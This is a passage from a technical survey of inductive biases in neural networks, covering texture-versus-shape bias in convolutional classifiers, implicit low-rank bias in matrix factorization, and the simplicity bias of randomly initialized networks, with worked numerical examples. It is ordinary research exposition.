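The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the conflict test may have been measuring this. A modern training procedure more than doubled the accuracy that the same network kept when local shape was disrupted, so the architecture alone does not fix the reliance. ResNet-50 depended much more on texture when they trained it on aerial photographs, and more on color when they trained it on medical images.

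Shuffling disrupts shape, but it also creates sharp lines where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54 percent with the lines alone and 7 percent with full shuffling. The lines therefore cause a considerable part of the drop in score, but not all of it.

A more serious difficulty is whether the disruptions were equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half of the texture, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two on a common scale. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and compute J, the spread between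 categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

so that 0 means the categories remain as easy to tell apart as before. They compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion and again suggests that texture matters more.

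The reversal depends on the hand-designed features. If they exaggerate the damage from warping, comparisons at equal measured damage will make texture look more important than it is. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with warping, so the studies differ in more than matched strength. The evidence does not yet settle which cue these networks rely on more, and the answer may depend on how a cue is removed.

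Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that gives 8 percent shape answers and 2 percent texture answers gets the same score as one that gives 80 percent and 20 percent. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognizing texture. Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they stored a network's weights with less and less precision. Its shape score on the conflict images rose, although on their own test it was becoming less sensitive to both shape and texture.

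Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images and records how high the correct category ranks among all the labels the network can give. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on this test, almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Three versions of OpenCLIP and three of DINOv2, which are transformers trained on very large image collections, all prefer shape on the new test. On the conflict images, only one of the OpenCLIP models clearly did. Kim and colleagues defend the new test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected for 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. This is a sensible way to check the test, but the expected results cannot also count as discoveries made with it.

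Both meanings of the phrase are still in use. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a move toward shape on the conflict images and, citing Burgert and colleagues, describes it only as a shift of preference. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, by contrast, Girija (2026) attributes the poor performance of convolutional networks on altered images to "a strong inductive texture bias". Girija adds a penalty on texture during training and reports that it reduces ResNet-50's texture bias from 55.11 to 29.73 percent. Such a penalty would probably lower the figure regardless of what had caused the preference.

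### The four questions applied to texture bias

If "texture bias" is just a name for the shape score, it cannot be measured apart from the choices on conflict images it is meant to explain. Researchers could separately measure how much a classifier relies on texture in ordinary photographs, then test whether that predicts its choices on conflict images. So far, the two main attempts to measure this reliance disagree about which cue matters more.

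Researchers have made more progress on where the preference for texture comes from. Much of it comes from the training photographs and how the training procedure crops and alters them, and a smaller part comes from the architecture. Convolution itself seems to contribute little. This account is still what Craver calls a mechanism sketch, because it does not explain how training on images that show only part of an object's outline changes the weights, or why the last layers discard shape information that earlier layers contain.

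The interventions are the strongest part of the case. Hermann and colleagues had reason to expect that random crops would push a network toward texture. When they replaced random crops with center crops, the shape score rose by about 5 to 9 points in all four networks they tested. They could predict the direction of the change from their account, but not its size.

Some versions of the texture-bias claim are specific enough to be refuted. One is that convolutional networks classify by texture because of their architecture, and the results with large letters, attention and altered training data all count heavily against it. Another is that random crops make a network classify by texture. This could be tested on photographs in which the objects are so small that most crops contain either the whole outline or none of it. If center crops raised the shape score just as much there, random crops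 could not be favoring texture by cutting off parts of outlines. But someone who claims only that a network has a texture bias can respond to the figure of 0.49 by saying that the new test measures something else, and nothing in the claim rules that out.

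## Matrix factorization: a precise claim about the optimizer, refuted and replaced

Researchers named texture bias after a behavior and then looked for its cause. Those who studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, started with the optimizer and predicted exactly which solution it would find. Their prediction was false, and the account that replaced it describes how training reaches a solution as well as which one it reaches.

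### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a linear model with two weights, x and y, is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. The model fits the example whenever x + 2y = 5. The solutions include (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), but for the new input (1, 0) they give 5, 3 and 1.

Gradient descent lowers half the squared error, ½(x + 2y − 5)². The gradient is the error, x + 2y − 5, times the input (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). At (0, 0) the error is −5. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the error is −2.5, and the second moves them to (0.75, 1.5). Each further step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm, about 2.24, as Zhang and colleagues' result for linear models implies.

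At (2, −1) the error is also −5, so the steps are the same, but they lead to (3, 1), which has a norm of about 3.16. The starting vector is perpendicular to the input, so training leaves its contribution to the solution unchanged. From any starting point, gradient descent ends at the closest solution to that point.

Changing the start is an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the example, the optimizer and the set of possible functions all stay the same. The explanation lets us predict that moving the start from (0, 0) to (2, −1) will change the answer for the new input from 1 to 3. It also lets us predict that changing the step size won't change where the weights end, as long as it stays below 0.4. An optimizer that adjusts one weight at a time can end elsewhere, because it does not keep to the direction (1, 2). If it starts at (0, 0) and adjusts x first, it fits the example at (5,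 0).

### The hope that a norm would explain networks too

Implicit regularization is a preference of this kind that comes from the optimizer's path rather than from a penalty in the training objective. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) traces its use as an explanation of deep learning to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) and to Zhang and colleagues. The idea was that it might explain why test error can keep falling as a network grows beyond the size it needs to fit its training data. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) reports that many researchers hoped the result for linear models would carry over to networks once someone found the right norm, which might depend on the architecture and the optimizer.

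It could not always be the ordinary norm of the function's coefficients. To see why, write the two weights of the example as squares, x = u² and y = v², and let gradient descent adjust u and v. The model can still produce any solution without negative numbers, including (1, 2). But the gradient for u now contains u itself as a factor, so a small u changes slowly and a larger one changes faster, and the same holds for v. The input is also twice as large for y as for x, so v grows at twice the relative rate of u. If x and y both start at a small value α and the steps are very small, then throughout training

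y = x²/α

With α = 1, training ends at about (1.35, 1.82). With α = 0.01 it ends at about (0.16, 2.42), and with α = 0.0001 at about (0.016, 2.49). As the start shrinks toward zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5). This solution has a larger norm than (1, 2), but it has the smallest sum x + y of any solution without negative numbers. The data and optimizer are the same as before, and only the way the weights enter the function has changed.

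### Filling in a table

Theorists wanted a model that was closer to a neural network but still simple enough to analyze, and many of them chose matrix completion. For example, a table might have a row for each viewer, a column for each film, and ratings in some of the cells, and the task is to fill in the rest. Razin and Cohen point out that this is a prediction problem, with the known entries as the training set and the missing entries as the test set. Any numbers in the empty cells are consistent with the known ones.

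The task becomes feasible if the true table has low rank. A table has rank 1 if one can assign a number to each row and column so that every entry is the product of its row's and column's numbers. If a 2 by 2 table of rank 1 has 2 in the upper right, 3 in the lower left and 6 in the lower right, the upper left entry must be 1. A table's rank is the smallest number of rank-1 tables that add up to it.

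Matrix factorization represents the table W as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, and trains the entries of both by gradient descent. This is equivalent to a two-layer neural network with no nonlinear step between the layers. A small inner dimension limits the rank of W, which is a restriction in Mitchell's sense. Theorists are more interested in the case where the inner dimension is large enough for W to be any table, so that only a preference could lead to low rank.

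Gradient descent directly on the table's entries shows no useful preference. A missing entry does not affect the training error, so its gradient is always zero, and if it starts at zero it stays there. The resulting table predicts zero for every missing rating and has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of any table that fits.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that training the factors gives a very different result. They generated symmetric 50 by 50 matrices of rank 2 and took 300 measurements of each, where each measurement was a random weighted sum of the entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries, so 300 measurements leave most of it undetermined. Gradient descent on a full-sized factorization still reconstructed the matrices well, as long as the factors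 started close to zero and the steps were small.

Gunasekar and colleagues used singular values to describe what gradient descent favored. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, and the singular values are the sizes of these pieces. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. In the runs with the smallest initial values and small steps, the resulting matrix had almost the lowest nuclear norm of any matrix that fit the measurements. Gradient descent still favored a low nuclear norm when they used only 25 measurements, far too few to recover the matrix, so the preference was present even where it could not lead to good predictions.

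Their conjecture concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose training starts from any full-rank matrix multiplied by a number α and runs until it converges. If the results approach a limit as α approaches zero, and that limit fits all the measurements, they conjecture that it has the smallest nuclear norm of any fitting matrix of the permitted kind (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues).

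Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for cases where the optimizer starts from a multiple of the identity matrix and the measurement matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result. The example with u² and v² is a simple instance. The matrices for observing single entries in a table often do not commute, and Gunasekar and colleagues had only experiments for such cases.

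### What depth adds

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), trained products of more than two matrices. They showed that the proof for commuting measurements extends to any number of layers. So if the nuclear norm fully described the optimizer's preference, depth should make no difference as the initialization shrinks toward zero. But Razin and Cohen report that deeper factorizations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately in Arora and colleagues' experiments. Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm describes the preference at any depth of two or more. The results could still be consistent with the nuclear norm if deeper factorizations merely get closer to the same limit from an initialization of realistic size.

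A formula in Menon and Yu (2025), *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, shows why depth might matter. It applies to balanced weights, for which neighboring layers match in a precise sense, as they approximately do after a small random start. With N layers, a singular value σ of the product then changes at a rate proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/N)

times the pull that the training error exerts on it. With one layer the exponent is 0, so large and small singular values respond equally to an equal pull. With two layers the exponent is 1, and a singular value of 1 changes 100 times as fast as one of 0.01. With three layers it changes about 464 times as fast. Growth that depends on present size gives an advantage to whichever pieces are already large, and more layers increase the advantage.

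### A matrix with one free entry

Razin and Cohen settled the question with a 2 by 2 matrix. The two off-diagonal entries are observed as 1, the lower right entry is observed as 0, and the upper left entry is free. In this example, lowering the effective rank raises the norm, as calculating both for several values of the free entry shows. The effective rank in the table is a continuous version of rank. It is 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

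| Free entry | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

A learner that minimizes the nuclear norm should set the free entry to 0. No value of that entry makes the rank exactly 1, but a learner that favors low rank should make it as large as possible.

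The course of training depends on the determinant, which for a 2 by 2 matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Suppose the off-diagonal entries have already reached 1, the free entry is a, and the lower right entry is d, so the determinant is ad − 1. If the determinant stays positive as d falls toward 0, a must be greater than 1/d. It must exceed 10 when d is 0.1, and 100 when d is 0.01. An exact fit has d = 0 and a determinant of −1, so while the determinant is positive, training can approach a fit to the observations only if a grows without limit.

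If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive. Its absolute value is the product of the singular values, and with two or more layers each singular value changes more and more slowly as it nears zero, so none of them can cross zero. Razin and Cohen's theorem also covers the part of training when the off-diagonal entries are only close to 1. It shows that every norm of the matrix is at least a constant divided by the square root of the training error, minus another constant. As the error goes to zero, every norm goes to infinity and the effective rank goes to 1.

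The theorem assumes gradient flow, balanced starting weights, at least two layers, and factors large enough to produce any matrix. The determinant must also be positive at the start. This happens half the time if the starting entries are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, since reversing the sign of one row reverses the sign of the determinant. Scaling the starting matrix down toward zero leaves that sign unchanged, so it does not help the norm view. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the training error reaches zero. Razin and Cohen prove that it does in only one case, where there are two layers and their starting product is proportional to the identity matrix. For other cases they rely on experiments, in which the free entry grew as the error fell, most clearly with three or more layers.

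The example also works when the lower right entry is not exactly 0. If it is 0.1 and the determinant starts positive, any exact fit that training reaches has a free entry of at least 10, and so a nuclear norm of at least 10.1. The smallest possible nuclear norm for these observations is 2.

Razin and Cohen acknowledge that they have not formally refuted the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues. The conjecture applies only if the results of training approach a limit that fits the observations, and Razin and Cohen's main example has no such limit. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) refutes the conjecture with a counterexample. Razin and Cohen's result is broader in one respect, because the same three observations count against every norm, so switching to a different norm would not save the norm view.

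### Rank that grows one step at a time

Razin and Cohen suggested that minimizing rank would be a more useful description than minimizing a norm. Li and colleagues turned this into a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. It begins with the best direction for a matrix of rank 1 and trains that matrix until it stops improving. If the matrix still does not minimize the error, the procedure adds a very small new piece in the direction that lowers the error fastest, which allows the rank to rise to 2, and trains again. It repeats this step until no new piece would help.

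Li and colleagues illustrate why gradient descent might behave like this with a case in which every entry is observed. Let the true matrix have eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on (for the matrices in question, these are also the singular values), and let training start at α times the identity matrix. Each piece then grows independently of the others, and its size at time t is

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt))

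For a tiny α, this stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly to μ at about time ln(1/α)/(2μ). Larger pieces rise earlier. With true values of 4, 2 and 1 and α equal to one millionth, the formula gives these sizes:

| Time | Piece with true size 4 | Piece with true size 2 | Piece with true size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

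The matrix is close to rank 1 at time 2.5 and close to rank 2 at time 5. A larger starting value makes these stages overlap. When the largest piece reaches 3, the others have reached about 0.7 and 0.3 if α = 0.1, but the second piece is only about 0.003 if α is one millionth.

When every entry is observed, training must eventually learn all the pieces, so the order in which it learns them does not affect the final matrix. The order does affect it when entries are missing, because training can fit the observations before the later pieces have grown. A preference for low rank can therefore arise even though the training objective does not include rank.

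For two layers, Li and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient flow from infinitely small initial weights follows the greedy procedure for smooth convex measures of error in general. Their argument also assumes, among other things, that a single direction lowers the error fastest at every stage. For three or more layers, they prove that training from a tiny multiple of the identity matrix follows a deeper version of the procedure, at least early in training. They also find that depth makes the stepwise growth less sensitive to the size of the initial weights, so it is more likely to occur at the sizes people use in practice.

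The greedy procedure does not always find the lowest possible rank. It can get stuck at a poor rank-1 matrix and move on to rank 2 even when another rank-1 matrix would have fitted. "Gradient descent minimizes rank" therefore only approximates what Li and colleagues propose.

Razin and Cohen also tried a nonlinear case. They filled in missing numbers in three- and four-dimensional arrays, eight entries long in each dimension, using a factorization that corresponds to a certain nonlinear network. Gradient descent from a small start again tended to find solutions of low rank, as rank is defined for such arrays. They had no theorem for this, but hypothesized that suitable notions of rank may be key to explaining generalization in deep learning. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) still calls rank minimization only "a potentially more useful interpretation".

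### Generalization without a suitable penalty

So far the dispute has been about which quantity the optimizer minimizes. Dauber and colleagues ask whether such a quantity must exist when a method generalizes. They study convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom. A standard theorem already guarantees that SGD generalizes on these problems. After T examples, its expected error exceeds the best possible by at most a constant divided by √T. The open question is whether a regularizer, a penalty that SGD implicitly keeps low, explains this success.

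They begin with an error function whose minima form a half-line, the points (s, 1) with s at least 0. The minimum closest to the origin is (0, 1). But the gradient at first has a horizontal component, so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves up and to the right, then straight up. With very small steps, it ends near (0.19, 1). Both points also minimize a second function, half the squared distance to the whole line containing the half-line, but on that function gradient descent goes straight to (0, 1). A penalty that always favored the same one of these two points would therefore give the wrong endpoint for at least one of the functions.

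From constructions of this sort, Dauber and colleagues derive three limits on regularizers:

- No single regularizer works for all convex problems. For any reasonable candidate, there is a problem on which SGD returns a point although another point has a lower penalty and no higher training error.
- Choosing the regularizer to suit the problem does not always help. They construct one problem on which every strongly convex regularizer (roughly, one that is itself a bowl with a single lowest point) fails in this way with a probability of at least 0.1.
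- On another problem, no regularizer of any shape is enough to guarantee generalization. Consider all the points that do at least as well as SGD's output on both training error and penalty. With a probability of at least 0.1, this set is so varied that on some other convex problem it could contain points that fit the training sample perfectly and still have a substantial expected error.

The last two results require the number of weights to be at least a certain fraction of the number of examples. With far more examples than weights, keeping the weights within a fixed distance of the origin is enough for generalization.

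None of this shows that SGD lacks an implicit bias. Dauber and colleagues remark that almost any plausible algorithm "can be said to be implicitly biased on any given distribution", which is much the same as the complaint against Argan's answer. They even have to exclude a penalty that is 0 almost everywhere and 1 on a scattered set of points that SGD never reaches, since such a penalty only restates where SGD does not go.

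Dauber and colleagues require a regularizer to explain generalization on every convex problem, so their results also leave open the possibility that a regularizer explains it together with facts about the particular problem. The results don't apply directly to matrix factorization, where the error is not a convex function of the factors, but they do show that a method can generalize for reasons other than a regularizer. Dauber and colleagues describe their examples as stable, which roughly means that replacing one training example changes the result very little, and stability can be used to prove generalization.

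### Estimating a penalty from a trained network

All these arguments concern models simple enough for mathematical analysis. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to measure the bias in networks that are too complex for such analysis. They assume that the trained weights minimize the training error plus some hidden penalty. At such a minimum, the gradients of the error and the penalty cancel. Since the gradient of the error can be computed, one can choose a family of penalties and look for the one whose gradient comes closest to canceling it.

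Suppose a model has a single weight w and a training error of ½(w − 3)², and training stops early, at w = 2. The gradient of the error there is −1. The penalty ½λw² has gradient 2λ there, so the two cancel when λ = 0.5, and minimizing the error plus this penalty also gives w = 2.

The example also shows how the method could produce an empty explanation. With one weight and one adjustable number, some λ will match almost any stopping point, so the match is no evidence for the penalty. A real network provides one equation per weight, and a penalty with only a few adjustable numbers may fail to satisfy them. Rudoler and colleagues report what share of the squared gradient the fitted penalty explains. They also remove the training technique under study, add the fitted penalty to the objective, and retrain to see whether they get the same model.

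They first tried the method on networks they had trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. It recovered medium penalties quite accurately. Very weak penalties left too little trace to recover, and very strong ones pushed so many weights toward zero that the two kinds of penalty became hard to distinguish.

Rudoler and colleagues next examined early stopping in linear regression, where theory predicts an exact penalty that fades as training continues. With ten weights, this penalty has 55 adjustable numbers, but one training run gives only ten equations. They recovered the predicted penalty by combining ten runs on different datasets. From a single run, they could fit only a simpler penalty with ten numbers, which differed from the predicted one. Yet retraining with this simpler penalty produced the same weights as early stopping. Two different penalties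 can therefore give the same result on the same data, so successful retraining does not show which one describes the bias.

Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, was a harder test. For linear models, theorists had linked it to a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Rudoler and colleagues fitted such a penalty to networks trained on handwritten digits. In narrow networks, the penalty's estimated strength rose at high dropout rates, as one might expect. But the penalty explained only a small share of the gradient, and networks retrained with it instead of dropout did not match the original test performance. From the rising estimates alone, a researcher could have concluded that dropout works by shrinking the weights.

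The method is also limited in explaining why training chose one exact fit over another. The gradient of the training error is zero at every exact fit, such as (1, 2) and (3, 1) for the equation x + 2y = 5, so it can't be used to detect a penalty from the final weights. Rudoler and colleagues can also compare each training step with the gradient, but very small steps of plain gradient descent follow the gradient exactly, which leaves no difference from which to estimate a penalty. The preference for a small norm comes from the starting point and the directions of the steps, so detecting it requires changing the starting point.

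### The four questions applied to low rank

Whether the bias toward low rank can be measured separately depends on what it is supposed to explain. The rank is a separate measurement if the question is why the missing entries come out right, because calculating it does not require their true values. But it only describes the result if the question is why training returned this matrix and not another, much as the shape score described a classifier's answers. The greedy procedure is more useful for the second question, because one can run it separately on the same observations and compare its result with that of ordinary gradient descent.

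The bias toward low rank requires a factorization with at least two layers, a start near zero, and singular values whose growth depends on their current size, all together. Gradient descent on the table's own entries lacks this size-dependent growth and leaves the missing entries at zero. It is a separate question whether randomly drawn factors that fit the observations would also tend to have low rank.

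Interventions support the account unusually well. In the simplest cases, it predicts the exact result of changing the starting point, and if every entry is observed, it predicts when each piece will appear. For deeper factorizations and missing entries, it mostly predicts only the direction of an effect, such as more accurate recovery with more layers if the true matrix has low rank.

The nuclear-norm conjecture was clearly refutable, since it has been refuted. Its successor is also refutable, because a run from a tiny initialization that satisfied the assumptions but did not build up rank in steps would count against it. Razin and Cohen's wider hypothesis about modern networks is much harder to refute, because it refers to notions of rank that nobody has yet defined for those networks. If a network fails to minimize one such notion, a defender can always propose another.

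## Networks with random weights: the bias measured as a prior over functions

The preference for low rank in matrix factorization comes from the way gradient descent changes the weights. A network may also favor some functions before training starts, because far more settings of the weights produce them than produce others. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Measuring it requires no training labels or optimizer.

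### The prior of a single unit

One can calculate the prior by hand for a very small network, such as a single unit with two binary inputs and a weight for each. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1 and outputs yes if the total is above zero. In this example, the two weights come independently from the same bell curve, centered on zero.

In a quarter of the draws both weights are positive, and the unit outputs yes for every input except 00. In another quarter both are negative, and it always outputs no. In the remaining half the weights have opposite signs, so the output for 11 depends on which weight has the larger absolute value.

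| Answers to 00, 01, 10 and 11 | P(f) |
|---|---|
| no, no, no, no | 1/4 |
| no, yes, yes, yes | 1/4 |
| no, no, yes, no | 1/8 |
| no, yes, no, no | 1/8 |
| no, no, yes, yes | 1/8 |
| no, yes, no, yes | 1/8 |
| any of the other ten functions | 0 |

There are 16 functions of two binary inputs, so a uniform prior would give each a probability of 1/16. The zero probabilities of ten functions are a restriction in Mitchell's sense, and the differences in probability among the other six are a preference. Both arise because the unit uses the same two weights for every input, so its outputs are not independent. If it outputs 1 for 01 and for 10, it must also output 1 for 11.

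The effect grows quickly with the number of inputs. A unit of this kind with seven inputs always outputs no if all seven weights are negative, which happens in 1 of 128 draws. If a coin toss decided the output for each of the 128 possible inputs, the chance of getting no every time would be 1 in 2^128. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cite a more general proof that such a unit produces every possible number of yes outputs with equal probability. Functions that output nearly all yes or nearly all no are rare among all functions, so the unit produces them much more often than coin tosses would.

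### Sampling functions of seven inputs

For larger networks, researchers estimate the prior by sampling. They draw a set of weights, record the network's outputs for all possible inputs, and repeat this many times. The estimate of P(f) is the share of draws that produced f.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random weights for networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them. If random weights produced every function equally often, the chance of any repeat in 10^10 draws, the size of their largest sample, would be about 1.5 × 10^-19.

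In fact, some functions appeared over and over. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probabilities closely followed the formula

P(f) = 1 / (88.7 × rank)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 percent, and the thousandth about 1 in 89,000. Drawing the weights from other distributions changed the curve very little.

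Valle Pérez and colleagues extend the formula to all 2^128 functions and estimate that their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is an extrapolation. A sample of 10^10 draws gives almost no information about functions rarer than 1 in 10^10, and that probability is only about eight orders of magnitude below that of the most common function.

The common functions were also simple. To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, each 0 or 1, with the inputs in numerical order. They then applied a version of the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which reads through the string and counts the new patterns needed to build it. For strings of this length, the complexity K is 7 times the number of patterns, averaged over reading forward and backward. The string 010101… needs three patterns (0, then 1, then a long repetition),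 so its K is 21. A string of coin tosses needs many more patterns. All the high-probability functions had a low K. Other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave a similar result.

### What the complexity bound establishes

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this pattern with an upper limit on the probability of a function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

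In the theory, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces f. No procedure can calculate this for every function, so in practice researchers use an estimate such as the Lempel-Ziv count. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. If a is 1, a function whose K is higher by 10 has a limit about a thousand times lower.

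The limit follows from a counting argument. Suppose f appears in one of every thousand draws. At most a thousand functions can be that common, so about ten bits are enough to identify f among them, given a description of the network and of how to draw its weights. Since that description is short, f has a short description too. A function with no short description therefore cannot be common. The argument is not specific to neural networks. Kamaludin Dingle had developed the bound with Camargo and Louis for a wide range of systems, and it also fits how RNA sequences fold and a model for pricing financial options.

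The bound does not imply that any function is common. A network that computed every function with probability 2^-128 would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that there is one. The evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

The bound also does not imply that every simple function is common, since it is only an upper limit. Mingard and colleagues (2023) give an example with five inputs. The function that outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal has a very regular string, 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 10^8 draws.

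K also depends on how one writes the function down, since listing the 128 inputs in a scrambled order would make many regular strings look irregular. Mingard and colleagues reply that a complicated order would take many bits to describe. This is a reasonable defense of numerical order for binary inputs, but photographs have no equally natural order.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their trained networks made more errors when the target function, which supplies the correct answers, was more complex. But all their networks had nearly the same bias, so some property other than the bias could have caused the good predictions on simple targets.

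Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the bias by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit. Valle Pérez and colleagues had used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers as they are. Doubling a ReLU unit's input doubles its output, so larger weights mostly rescale the network's output without changing its yes/no answers. Tanh, by contrast, squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In a tanh network with large weights, a small difference between two inputs can grow from layer to layer until the network gives them unrelated answers, which is known as the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues had shown in 2023 that with infinitely many layers of infinite width and ever larger weights, the answers become independent and the prior becomes uniform.

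Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units and raised σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8. They drew 10^8 sets of weights to estimate the priors. At σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of ReLU networks. Its bias toward simple functions weakened as σ_w rose but remained large. They estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

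Even a strong bias toward simple functions may not make a random network likely to compute one, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^-K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this at σ_w = 1. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with K = 120 would together be about a million (2^20) times as probable as those with K = 20. At σ_w = 8, random networks are overwhelmingly likely to compute complex functions, although any given simple function is still far more probable than any given complex one.

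Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of these at random gets half of the test inputs wrong on average. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 had significantly lower test error than those with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. The function learned most often with σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the functions learned with σ_w = 8 were typically more complex. In an experiment with 100 training inputs, the two groups did not overlap in 10,000 samples, with K below about 70 for σ_w = 1 and above about 70 for σ_w = 8.

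In the same experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen maximum. For the learner that picks at random, test error was lowest when the maximum equaled the complexity of the target, and it rose steadily as they allowed more complex functions. For the networks with σ_w = 1, raising the maximum above the target's complexity made little difference, because these networks hardly ever returned functions more complex than the target. A strong enough preference for simple functions can therefore have much the same effect as a restriction, while leaving the network able to fit complex targets.

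### Predicting what training will return

If the prior explains what networks learn, it should be possible to predict the result of training from it. Mingard and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. The rule combines the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under a given function. Here the likelihood is 1 if the function fits all the labels and 0 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule therefore removes the functions that do not fit and scales up the rest:

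P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S), for every f that fits the training set S

P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training data. For the single unit with two inputs, suppose the only training example is a yes for the input 10. Three functions fit, with priors of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. P(S) is then 1/2, and the three functions have new probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first two answer yes to 11, so a trained unit should answer yes to 11 with a probability of 3/4.

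There are 2^128 functions, too many to do this calculation for each one, so Mingard and colleagues group them by complexity. At each level of K, they take the five functions with the fewest errors and estimate how often these would fit a random training set of m examples. They use (1 − ε)^m for a function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs. By this formula, a function that is wrong on 4 of the 128 inputs fits about 13 percent of training sets with 64 examples. The exact figure is about 6 percent, because no input appears twice in a training set. They then average the results for the five functions and multiply by the prior probability of that level of complexity.

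The approximation is crude, but it worked well when Mingard and colleagues compared it with networks trained from 1,000 different initializations and training sets. For three targets and several training set sizes, it reproduced the main features of the learned functions' complexity at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. Using one or fifty functions at each level instead of five made little difference.

The calculation does not use any trained network, which makes the agreement informative. It does use the target's answers to all 128 inputs, which are needed to identify the functions with the fewest errors. It can therefore explain what training returns when the target is known, but cannot forecast the result for an unknown target. It also leaves out gradient descent, so the agreement suggests that any preference the optimizer adds is small in this setting.

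Mingard and colleagues looked for the same pattern in images, with tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, which likewise pushes tanh networks toward the chaotic regime. For the digits, they also sampled 20,000 sets of random weights and estimated how densely the boundaries between classes lay around the images. By this measure, raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made the untrained networks much more complex. Giving a quarter or half of the training images wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks. These results agree with those for seven inputs, but Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihood for images, so they could only compare the general pattern, not repeat the prediction.

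### Which parts of the network produce the bias

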